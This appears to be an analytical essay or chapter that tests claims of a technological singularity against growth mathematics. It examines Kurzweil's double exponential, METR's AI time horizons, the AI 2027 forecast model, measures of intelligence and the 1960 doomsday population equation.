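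Felten's argument applies to both. Exponential growth is common, for example in bank balances and national economies, and computing is remarkable only for how fast it has grown. A literal singularity would require the doubling time to shrink to zero, but under Moore's law it stays the same. This is the case r = 1 in the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, where A does not become infinite in finite time.

Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows super-exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment under the post that the growth rate of the human population rose over the long run from about 0.001 per cent a year to 1 per cent. Felten seems to have overstated his claim, but the objection concerns human history as a whole and does not affect his argument about computers.

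### An exponential curve has no knee

On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots upwards. People call the bend the "knee" of the curve, and it is tempting to place the singularity there. But the bend depends on where the chart ends. If a quantity doubles every two years, then

2^((t + 20)/2) = 1,024 × 2^(t/2)

Moving twenty years along the curve therefore has the same effect as multiplying the numbers on the vertical axis by 1,024. The table gives the curve's height in various years as a percentage of the full height of each of three charts.

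| Year | Chart ending in 2006 | Chart ending in 2026 | Chart ending in 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 3.1% | 0.003% | 0.000003% |
| 2006 | 100% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 2016 | – | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| 2026 | – | 100% | 0.1% |
| 2036 | – | – | 3.1% |
| 2046 | – | – | 100% |

All three charts have exactly the same shape. In each, the quantity is still near zero ten years before the end of the chart and then rises steeply. The steep rise on the first chart happens around 2006, but on the second chart 2006 is in the flat part.

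Kevin Kelly made this argument about twenty years ago in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. In its charts, by Philip Winston, a point where the curve looks vertical comes to look flat as the chart is extended ten years at a time. Kelly concludes that every point on an exponential curve is a singularity. It would be better to say that no point is, because on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, exponential growth is a straight line and no year stands out.

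Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) illustrates exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board and twice as many on each square after it. The first half of the board takes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field. The whole board takes 18 million trillion. Kurzweil counted slightly more than 32 doublings in computer performance since the Second World War and concluded that computing was about to enter the second half of the board.

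But the doubling from square 32 to square 33 is just like the one before it. The story has a turning point because the emperor owns a limited amount of rice. If he owned ten times as much, he would run out three or four squares later. So someone who says computing has reached the knee of the curve needs to name something outside the curve, such as a stock that is running out or a task that machines will soon be able to do.

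### Are the doubling times shrinking?

An exponential with a fixed doubling time fails the growth test, but real trends might not be exponential. The research group Epoch AI gives growth rates for several inputs to AI in its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026), last updated in November. Rahman (2024) gives another in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*. In September 2026, Epoch AI also estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

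| Quantity | Change per year | Doubling time | Is the doubling time changing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models | 5× since 2020 | 5.2 months | No, it has been steady |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× since 2024 | 9 months | Yes, it has lengthened from under 5 months in 2023 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× since 2023 | 1.7 years | No clear trend; gains come in spurts |
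| Performance of machine-learning hardware | 1.35× | 2.3 years | No, one doubling time describes the whole trend |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | falls 13-fold | halves in about 3.2 months | Unknown; the estimate is an average |

None of these figures is evidence that the doubling time is shrinking. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* comes closest, reporting that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That is very fast, but one year's growth can't show whether growth is speeding up.

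Trends in chip performance can easily mislead over short periods. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. Someone who measured only one of these periods would have concluded either that progress had stopped or that it had suddenly accelerated.

Most of the growth in training computation also comes from developers spending more, rather than from better machines. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 1.49-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the fivefold growth in computation. How fast spending rises depends on investors as well as engineers. Epoch AI expects these trends to continue through 2030.

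The price of a benchmark score varies a lot with the benchmark. Epoch AI gives the example of a 75 per cent score on a PhD-level science test. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the price of that score fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. This 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, is much steeper than the average. But a price that keeps falling at this rate never reaches zero, so the amount a dollar buys never becomes infinite.

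### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil thinks that computing has grown faster than Moore's law suggests. His law of accelerating returns applies to any evolutionary process, which for him includes technology as well as life. Each stage supplies the tools for creating the next, so progress is exponential. As the process becomes more useful, people also put more resources into it, which makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially. A single technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but Kurzweil expects a new one to take over each time. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology in this series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

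His evidence in 2001 was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. On a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth is a straight line, they formed a curve that bent upwards. Computer speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil's model has three ingredients: the power of computers, the world's knowledge of how to build them, and the amount of money people spend on computing. Power is proportional to knowledge. Knowledge, W, grows at a speed proportional to power multiplied by spending, and spending grows exponentially on its own. This gives

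dW/dt = c × e^(at) × W

where c and a are constants. The solution is a double exponential, W = exp((c/a) × e^(at)), times a constant. Kurzweil made a slip here: the formula he printed simplifies to the exponential of t², for which the growth rate rises by the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Neither version reaches infinity at a finite date.

The curve that Kurzweil fitted to the data is a true double exponential. It sets the logarithm (to base 10) of the calculations per second that $1,000 buys equal to

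6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

and it gives these values:

| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | about 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2045 | about 10^24 | 8 months |
| 2100 | about 10^58 | 4 months |
| 2200 | about 10^225 | 5 weeks |

The doubling time halves about every 57 years and never reaches zero. Kurzweil has always accepted this. In his 2001 essay, he describes the singularity as the "nearly vertical phase" of growth, but adds that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calls the word "singularity" a metaphor and writes that "exponential growth does not imply infinity". The growth rate also has no knee, because it is an ordinary exponential.

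A growth curve can be finite at every date and still reach physically impossible values. In the *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil estimates the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing power in about 2131.

In an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil explained why he had not chosen an even faster law. He found it hard to justify in theory a growth rate proportional to knowledge raised to a power above 1, and thought a logarithm easier to defend. He gave the internet as an example. When the number of users doubles, the network serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of its size. The total value for n users is then n log n, and growth at that rate gives a double exponential. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because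 he also found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

Sandberg objects that Kurzweil's model assumes its finite result, because spending on computing rises at a fixed rate whatever the computers achieve. If better technology made the economy richer and the economy then spent more on computing, the feedback would be stronger and the equations would reach infinity at a finite date. This is a fair criticism of the model, but hardly a reason to expect an actual infinity. Whether the law of accelerating returns is singular therefore depends on one assumption about budgets, which Kurzweil does not defend.

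Critics sometimes attribute the infinity to Kurzweil anyway. In 2005 he wrote that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, and that people would make another twenty years' worth in fourteen years, then the same again in seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess continues the series as 14, 7, 3.5, 1.75 and so on. After fifteen steps, about 27 years from the start, a century's change takes eight hours. Bess calls this the absurd consequence of exponential growth. But intervals that keep halving add up to 28 years, so Bess has described a process that reaches infinity in 2028.

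Kurzweil's actual premise is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Under that premise, each successive twenty years' worth of progress, measured at the starting rate, takes about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. The second interval is roughly half the first, but the later ones shrink more and more slowly, and their sum grows without limit. Around 2144, the rate would reach a century's change every eight hours. That may still be absurd, but not for the reason Bess gives.

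Evidence since 2001 casts doubt on the double exponential. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. His formula implies a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. The actual gain is about one-twentieth of that, a lag of only about four years at the predicted pace. The lack of the predicted acceleration is a bigger problem for the formula. A gain of 11,200-fold means that computing power per dollar doubled about every 16 months. In remarks on *Ray Kurzweil*, a page of updates on his work, Kurzweil puts the total gain since 1939 at 75 quadrillion-fold, or one doubling every 18 months on average. The recent pace is only slightly faster than that average.

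Kurzweil describes the 2024 version of the chart as a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth. This record is still extraordinary, and it supports his claim that the trend would survive changes of technology, but it gives little support to the claim that the trend is speeding up.

### Why 2045?

If neither curve has a special point, the date of 2045 has to come from somewhere else. Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, explains that the machine intelligence created in that year will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. The calculation, as AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it, goes like this:

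- All living human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second.
- The world will spend at least $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000.
- The computers produced in one year will therefore have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The billion comes from dividing a trillion dollars by a thousand. On the same figures, the computers produced in a year will match all human brains combined in the early 2030s. Kurzweil says that this will not be the singularity because it will not expand human intelligence profoundly enough. AI Impacts objects that there is no explanation of why machine capacity equal to all of humanity's would not transform the world but a billion times as much would. It suggests that the later date might make sense as an upper bound, by which something disruptive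 should already have happened.

Choosing a different level of computing power would move the date. Under Kurzweil's formula, computing power reaches a thousandth of the 2045 level about seven years earlier, a tenth of it a little over two years earlier, and ten times it a little over two years later. At the pace since 2005, tenfold growth takes four and a half years and thousandfold growth takes thirteen.

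Kurzweil could reply that this is a strength. He made a similar point in 2001, when he argued that his estimate of the brain's capacity could be wrong by orders of magnitude without moving his dates by many years. That is a good defence of his forecast of roughly when computers will pass a certain level against someone who disputes the inputs. But the forecast is robust because computers take only a few years to get from one level to the next, which is equally true everywhere on the curve.

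Kurzweil has also changed the level of intelligence he predicts for 2045 while keeping the date. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him as saying that humans will multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold that year by merging with AI. This differs from his 2005 version, which compared newly built machines with all human brains. By 2024 the gain was a millionfold, and in September 2026 itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still held to that figure. Slower growth than he expected could justify a lower figure for the same year, but then he would be fitting the level to the date, and the date would no longer mark the arrival of anything in particular.

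AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil agrees hardware is not enough and software matters even more, but he argues only that understanding of the brain is growing exponentially, without comparing its pace to that of hardware. The 2045 calculation counts operations per second, so predicting intelligence from it would require knowing how much intelligence those operations would produce.

### What computing power buys

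If intelligence rose in proportion to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022. Thorstad thinks many people will find this implausible, and asks anyone who accepts it to say what kind of intelligence they mean. He cites 2022 work by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used had grown exponentially, but performance had improved only linearly.

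In a simple model of this pattern, ability grows with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase in computing adds the same amount of ability. Exponential growth in computing then gives linear growth in ability, and double exponential growth in computing gives exponential growth in ability. Ability becomes infinite only if computing does. For intelligence to grow exponentially from hardware alone, computing would therefore need something like Kurzweil's double exponential growth, which the record since 2005 does not show.

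Whether growth is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo points, and a fixed gain in points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in those odds. This weakens any claim that the returns in chess were small, but it doesn't show that intelligence is proportional to the number of transistors.

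The study is now dated, since most of the growth in large language models came after it. By 2026 developers were training leading language models with about 10,000 times as much computation as in 2020. According to Epoch AI, more computing power, electricity and data have consistently produced better performance, yet its index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen in a straight line. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, in September 2024. Since then the best models have gained 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this ability.

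So the score still rises linearly while computation grows exponentially, as Thorstad would expect. If training computation grows fivefold a year, a gain of 14 points a year is about 6 points per doubling. But the score began rising more than twice as fast when a new kind of model arrived, while training computation kept growing at its old rate. A forecast based only on the computing trend, however accurate, would have missed this change. The relation between computing power and ability depends on how people use the computers, and it can change within a few months.

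Thorstad invited defenders of the singularity to supply a plausible measure of intelligence that rises exponentially. The price of a given benchmark score is falling fast enough that a dollar buys about 13 times as many answers each year, but this measures how cheaply machines can do something they can already do. A thousand copies of a mediocre scientist are not the same as one brilliant scientist, though they could get a lot of work done. We also can't tell from a straight line on an index what the next ten points will make possible. Thorstad's evidence is strong against the claim that intelligence multiplies along with transistors, but much weaker against the possibility that modest gains in ability will have enormous effects.

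### When a smooth trend crosses a threshold

The best defence of the argument from computing power is that a smooth change in an input can carry a system past a point where the effects change abruptly. Sandberg describes an economic model of this kind by Robin Hanson. The price of computers falls steadily, as under Moore's law. At first people buy computers that make human workers more productive, because machines able to replace the workers cost too much. Once the price of such machines falls below the cost of human labour, businesses start to replace people, and wages fall along with the price of computers. The economy then doubles in months rather than years. The transition could take only a few years, and the model does not assume that technological progress ever speeds up.

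This reasoning is sound, and it shows that Felten's argument can't settle whether computers will transform the world. But the transition in Hanson's model is abrupt because the model assumes that machines can substitute for workers and that at some point they become the cheaper choice. If machines could only assist people, the same price curve would produce no such transition. The price trend can help estimate when machines will reach the threshold once we know where it is, but it is no evidence that a threshold exists.

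Some AI researchers report that certain abilities appear suddenly as models grow larger, which would be a different kind of threshold. Thorstad accepts that this happens and that a series of such leaps could in theory lead to superintelligence, but sees no argument yet that makes this outcome likely. A sudden gain in one ability at one model size doesn't show that a larger gain lies ahead. A chart of computing power doesn't show what machines will be able to do at a given level of power or how large the effects will be, so anyone who forecasts a singularity from one would have to specify those abilities and give evidence that the effects would be as large as they claim.

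## When the infinity lies in the measure and not in the thing measured

The same improvement in chess programs can be linear in Elo points and exponential in winning odds, and both descriptions are correct. Ord explains that the more basic quantity is a player's strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Elo points are a logarithm of strength, so 400 extra points mean ten times the strength.

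Suppose a program gains 400 points every ten years, and leave draws aside:

| Year | Elo rating | Strength | Chance of beating the year-0 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,600 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 2,000 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 20 | 2,400 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 30 | 2,800 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The rating rises in a straight line, the strength grows exponentially, and the chance of winning flattens out just below 100 per cent. Ord thinks overall measures of AI progress have the same problem, and that it is often unclear whether any scale is the natural one.

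### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Some conclusions hold on many scales. The table shows how three kinds of growth look when one plots the logarithm of A, or 1 − 1/A, instead of A.

| Growth of A | log A | 1 − 1/A |
|---|---|---|
| exponential, e^t | t, a straight line | gets closer to 1 forever |
| double exponential, e^(e^t) | e^t, exponential | gets closer to 1 forever |
| hyperbolic, 1/(T − t) | −log(T − t), infinite at time T | a straight line that reaches 1 at time T |

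The logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential, so the claim that AI is improving super-exponentially means little until the speaker names the scale. But taking the logarithm does not remove a singularity. If A passes every finite level before some date, so does log A, though much more slowly. A millionth of a year (about half a minute) before its singularity, the hyperbola in the table has reached a million, while its natural logarithm is only about 14.

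Ord calls two measures similar if, whenever one grows without bound, the other does too. His tests for singular growth, including the one for feedback that comes in rounds, give the same result on all similar measures, so nobody has to settle the right scale for intelligence before asking whether it would reach infinity on a given date.

The scale in the last column is not similar to A. It maps every number from 1 to infinity to a number between 0 and 1, so the hyperbola becomes a straight line that reaches 1 and can stop there. The reverse change of scale can create an infinity. If a test score rises by one percentage point a month and has ten points to go, then 1 divided by the share of wrong answers becomes infinite in ten months.

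### Coordinate singularities

Physicists call an infinity of this kind a coordinate singularity. Karl Schwarzschild's mathematical description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained one at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates he had used and disappeared in others. The singularity at the centre of the black hole remains in all coordinates, and physicists call it essential.

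A more familiar example is Mercator's map, on which the North Pole lies infinitely far above the equator. If an explorer 100 kilometres from the Pole walks 20 kilometres a day towards it, her position on the map goes to infinity on the fifth day, even though she walks at an ordinary pace and reaches the Pole.

Ord's example for AI is the mean time between failures, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system does one task an hour and its reliability, the share of tasks it gets right, rises by 0.1 percentage points a month.

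| Month | Reliability | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 100 hours |
| 5 | 99.5% | 200 hours |
| 9 | 99.9% | 1,000 hours |
| 9.9 | 99.99% | 10,000 hours |
| 10 | 100% | infinite |

The last column is exactly hyperbolic, because it equals 1,000 hours divided by the number of months left. In month 10 the system goes from one mistake in a thousand tasks to none, which is useful but not the upheaval that someone who saw only that column might expect. Perfect reliability is rare but not paradoxical. A simple program can play noughts and crosses without ever losing, so its mean time between losses is already infinite.

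No finite test could confirm such an infinity. A system that fails on 0.3 per cent of tasks still has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 1,000 of them without a failure.

Any quantity can be put on a bounded scale, so the existence of such a scale doesn't show that an infinity lies only in the measure. If a model predicts infinitely many computers in 2045, its author can plot 1 divided by the number of computers, which falls to zero, but the world would still have to contain infinitely many computers. It is more useful to ask what the world would be like if the measure reached infinity. This distinguishes a machine that makes no mistakes on a certain list of tasks, which is possible, from an infinite number of machines, which is not.

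### METR's time horizon

The most widely quoted measure of AI ability is what METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, calls the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50 per cent. It is somewhat like a mean time between failures.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculated its figures until the middle of this year. METR had 228 tasks, mostly in software. It timed professionals, typically about four per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For the 29 per cent of tasks without valid times, it used an expert's estimate. Each AI then tried the tasks several times. An AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer, so METR fitted a smooth curve to the results and read off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

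The choice of 50 per cent matters a lot. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β measures how steeply success falls with length. In August 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, listed METR's first results for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the same curve puts the 99 per cent horizon at roughly half a minute. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, so this last figure is only what the formula implies.

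If every hour of a task carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, an AI that gets through 99 per cent of hours without one has a horizon of 69 hours, the length of task it finishes half the time. At 99.9 per cent, its horizon is 693 hours, and at 100 per cent it is infinite. Ord concludes that an infinite horizon would mean only that an AI does the kinds of task in the benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they are. It could still be uncreative or slow to learn from new experience, and another AI might solve much harder problems of the same kind with far less computing power.

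A version of the measure that compares AI with people has already come close to giving an infinite result. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines the horizon as the task length at which the success curves of AI and humans cross. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this gives the figure in the title, which is about 840,000 years. But the horizon falls to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do twice as well on METR's longest tasks as the people METR paid. When two curves are almost parallel, a slight change in slope can move their crossing point a long way, so the 444 billion probably reflects the geometry more than the model.

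### The 2026 results

METR's ordinary time horizons have grown quickly. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a plausible range from 170 to 729. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, scored about 12 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Cotra still did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95 per cent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

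METR was running out of long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. In May it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published METR's results from a new suite of much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that in these results, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

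The new suite also includes tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ord had this sort of gap in mind. Much recent progress comes from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the horizon on such problems could in principle go to infinity while performance elsewhere levels off.

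METR itself stresses the limits of this measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. The person is also more like a new hire than someone who already knows the project. The tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and AI does worse on messier ones. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

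Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to quantify part of this gap. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own research work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios depend on the extrapolation method as well as the models, but they are consistent with METR's warning.

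Even within software, equal multiples of the horizon are not equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI, separately from how long it takes a person. They found that difficulty hardly rises with length among tasks that take a person between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Exponential growth in the horizon need not mean exponential, or even linear, growth in any reasonable measure of capability.

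The speed of the trend is better established than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

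METR's first paper found that an exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a finite date. The doubling time was then about seven months, so 3.6 months is a considerable acceleration. Part of it could come from the choice of tasks, because when METR changed its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 without any new models. The rest seems real, but the horizon could still stay finite at every date with a shorter doubling time.

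### The AI 2027 curve

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, took the infinity more seriously. One of the group's forecasting methods extended METR's trend to predict when a "superhuman coder", an AI better than the best human programmers, would arrive. The model included both ordinary exponential growth and a super-exponential option in which each doubling of the horizon took 10 per cent less time than the one before.

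That option reaches infinity whatever the data are, because each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes five months, the second takes 4.5 and the third 4.05, and infinitely many doublings take a total of 5/0.1 = 50 months.

| Doublings needed | Growth in the horizon | Time if every doubling takes 5 months | Time if each is 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 50 months | 32.6 months |
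| 20 | about a million-fold | 100 months | 43.9 months |
| 40 | about a trillion-fold | 200 months | 49.3 months |
| infinitely many | infinite | never | 50 months |

Under this option, how capable AI is today barely affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks the horizon must grow a million-fold, then discovers that current models are a million times worse than everyone believed. The forecast slips by less than six months, whereas with a steady doubling time it would slip by more than eight years.

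titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, attacked the model in June, including the case for super-exponential growth. The forecasters answered in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They conceded "important limitations and a few outright errors", and said that fixing everything titotal and another critic had found moved one forecaster's median date for the superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They disagreed that this made the model bad, since the alternative to an imperfect model was intuition alone. They had also never treated the super-exponential option as certain; one of them had given it a 45 per cent chance.

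There is a reasonable argument for a curve that goes to infinity. If an AI could match people on tasks of every length, its horizon relative to people would be infinite, and an exponential curve would never reach that value. The infinity is therefore a coordinate singularity rather than a fault in the model, and the state it describes is at least possible. The model's weakness is its assumption that each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the last. That figure and the length of the first doubling determine when the curve reaches infinity, and a few years of data could hardly establish that doublings would keep shortening at that rate indefinitely.

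The group's next model, released in December 2025, lets users set how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last. At a value of 1, the horizon grows exponentially with the effective computing power used in training. This makes the assumption visible and open to argument, but the forecast still depends heavily on the value users choose.

Early measurements fell well below the steep curve. A commenter under tdo's post pointed out that it predicted four hours at 80 per cent success for the end of 2025, when GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Naam finds that by autumn 2026 the scenario's horizons were more than 110 times those OpenAI and Google had measured in their own work. Naam's comparison is less fair, because it sets a forecast about benchmark tasks against results on messy real ones. Neither comparison can refute this general type of curve, because a slower first doubling or a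 smaller percentage would fit the same data and put the infinity later.

### Does "infinitely intelligent" mean anything?

Intelligence, unlike a time horizon, may not have a unit, and some critics hold that it is meaningless to say it could grow a thousandfold, let alone to infinity. Thorstad lists several writers who doubt that general intelligence is a coherent concept, or that machines could have it. He grants that the worry is serious, but assumes for the sake of argument that the concept is sound so that he can concentrate on growth.

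Ord separates two difficulties. The first is that people disagree about what to measure and how to weight it. If one system scores 90 in mathematics and 40 in writing, and another scores 60 in both, the first system has the higher average. If writing counts twice, the other system does. The second difficulty would remain even if everyone agreed on how to rank all systems. A ranking shows that one system is more intelligent than another, but not by how much, and without amounts there can be no growth rate.

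An IQ score places a person within a population, with 15 points for each standard deviation, so about one person in a billion should score 190 or more. A machine with an IQ of 1,000 would be rarer than any person who has ever lived, but we couldn't infer from the score what it could do. If all we have is a ranking, calling a machine "infinitely intelligent" can mean at most that it ranks above everything else.

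In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. A system that learns a game from ten examples is then more intelligent than one that needs ten million, even if they end up playing equally well. Efficiency is a ratio with the input in the denominator, so a system that needed no input would have an infinite score. But Chollet counts built-in knowledge as an input along with experience, so a system can't get an infinite score just by starting with the answers. Thorstad mentions the definition as one way for defenders of the singularity to say what they mean.

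Another AI researcher, Marcus Hutter, argued in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) from a measure with a maximum. He and Shane Legg had defined an agent's intelligence roughly as

Υ = Σ 2^(−K) × V

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes it, so simple environments count for more. The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score cannot exceed 1. The best possible agent, which Hutter calls AIXI, is a mathematical ideal that no real computer can run. Anyone who adopts this measure and also predicts infinite intelligence contradicts themselves.

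Hutter's bound rules out an infinite score, but not machines that far surpass people. A system whose reliability goes from 99 to 99.9999 per cent gains less than one percentage point but makes a ten-thousandth as many mistakes. Similarly, a small rise near the top of Hutter's scale could have very large effects. His measure also doesn't include how fast an agent thinks, and he treats an explosion of speed separately.

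Chalmers responds to doubts about general intelligence by arguing that the case for an intelligence explosion doesn't need the concept, or a single number that combines different capacities (Thorstad acknowledges this reply in a note). The case needs one capacity that makes systems with more of it better at creating systems with still more, and the ability to design AI is the obvious candidate. It also needs the other capacities people care about, such as scientific or strategic ability, to rise along with that one.

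The reply answers the charge of meaninglessness, but it makes the argument depend on facts about which abilities are correlated. Chalmers also requires that increases in the self-feeding capacity bring proportionate increases in the ability to create systems that have it, and checking whether they are proportionate again requires a numerical scale. For AI design, that scale could perhaps be the time or money that a fixed piece of research takes. METR's November results suggest that the capacity must be broader than coding. AI research also includes designing good tests, and models that could do a week of programming did not produce a test that METR's staff wanted to use.

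## Does past growth point to a date?

Many singularity dates come from fitting a curve to historical data and finding the year in which the curve becomes infinite. World population is a good test of this method because researchers agree on how to count people, though they disagree on how to measure intelligence. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) applied the method to population and arrived at Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

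### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues assumed that the growth rate of the human population rises with the number of people, which produces hyperbolic growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as the bottle fills. But the researchers reasoned that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at keeping its members alive.

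They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found that this formula fitted best:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left halves. The typical estimate lies about 7 per cent from the curve, and the date has a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The paper also calculates how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the evidence of their own day: Charlemagne within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

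*Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) lists the years in which the population reached each new billion, so the formula is easy to check.

| Date | Population in the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
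| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| November 2025 | 179 billion | about 8.2 billion | 99% |

For more than thirty years after publication, the world had more people than the formula predicts, so a check of the totals in 1987 would have seemed to support it. But the growth rate, which can only rise in the formula, had already peaked at 2.1 per cent a year around 1970, and it has since fallen by half. The population didn't drop below the curve until the mid-1990s, about 25 years after the growth rate peaked. Growth rates are therefore a better test of a forecast like this than totals, which take so long to reflect a change.

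Even at the late end of its margin of error, which puts the infinity in the middle of 2032, the formula gives more than 30 billion people today. It also fails for the distant past, since the paper noted that it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

### Why population growth slowed

The economist David Roodman thinks the authors chose a Friday the 13th as a joke (*Modeling the Human Trajectory*, 2020). But they were serious about birth control, and wanted a mechanism to hold the population steady, which they said meant cutting the average family to just above two children. World fertility halved from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to figures in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020).

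For most of history, better technology mainly meant more food, and more food meant more people. More people had more ideas, which improved technology further. Eventually, higher output stopped leading to more people. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that advanced technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. No one could have predicted this change from the 24 population estimates.

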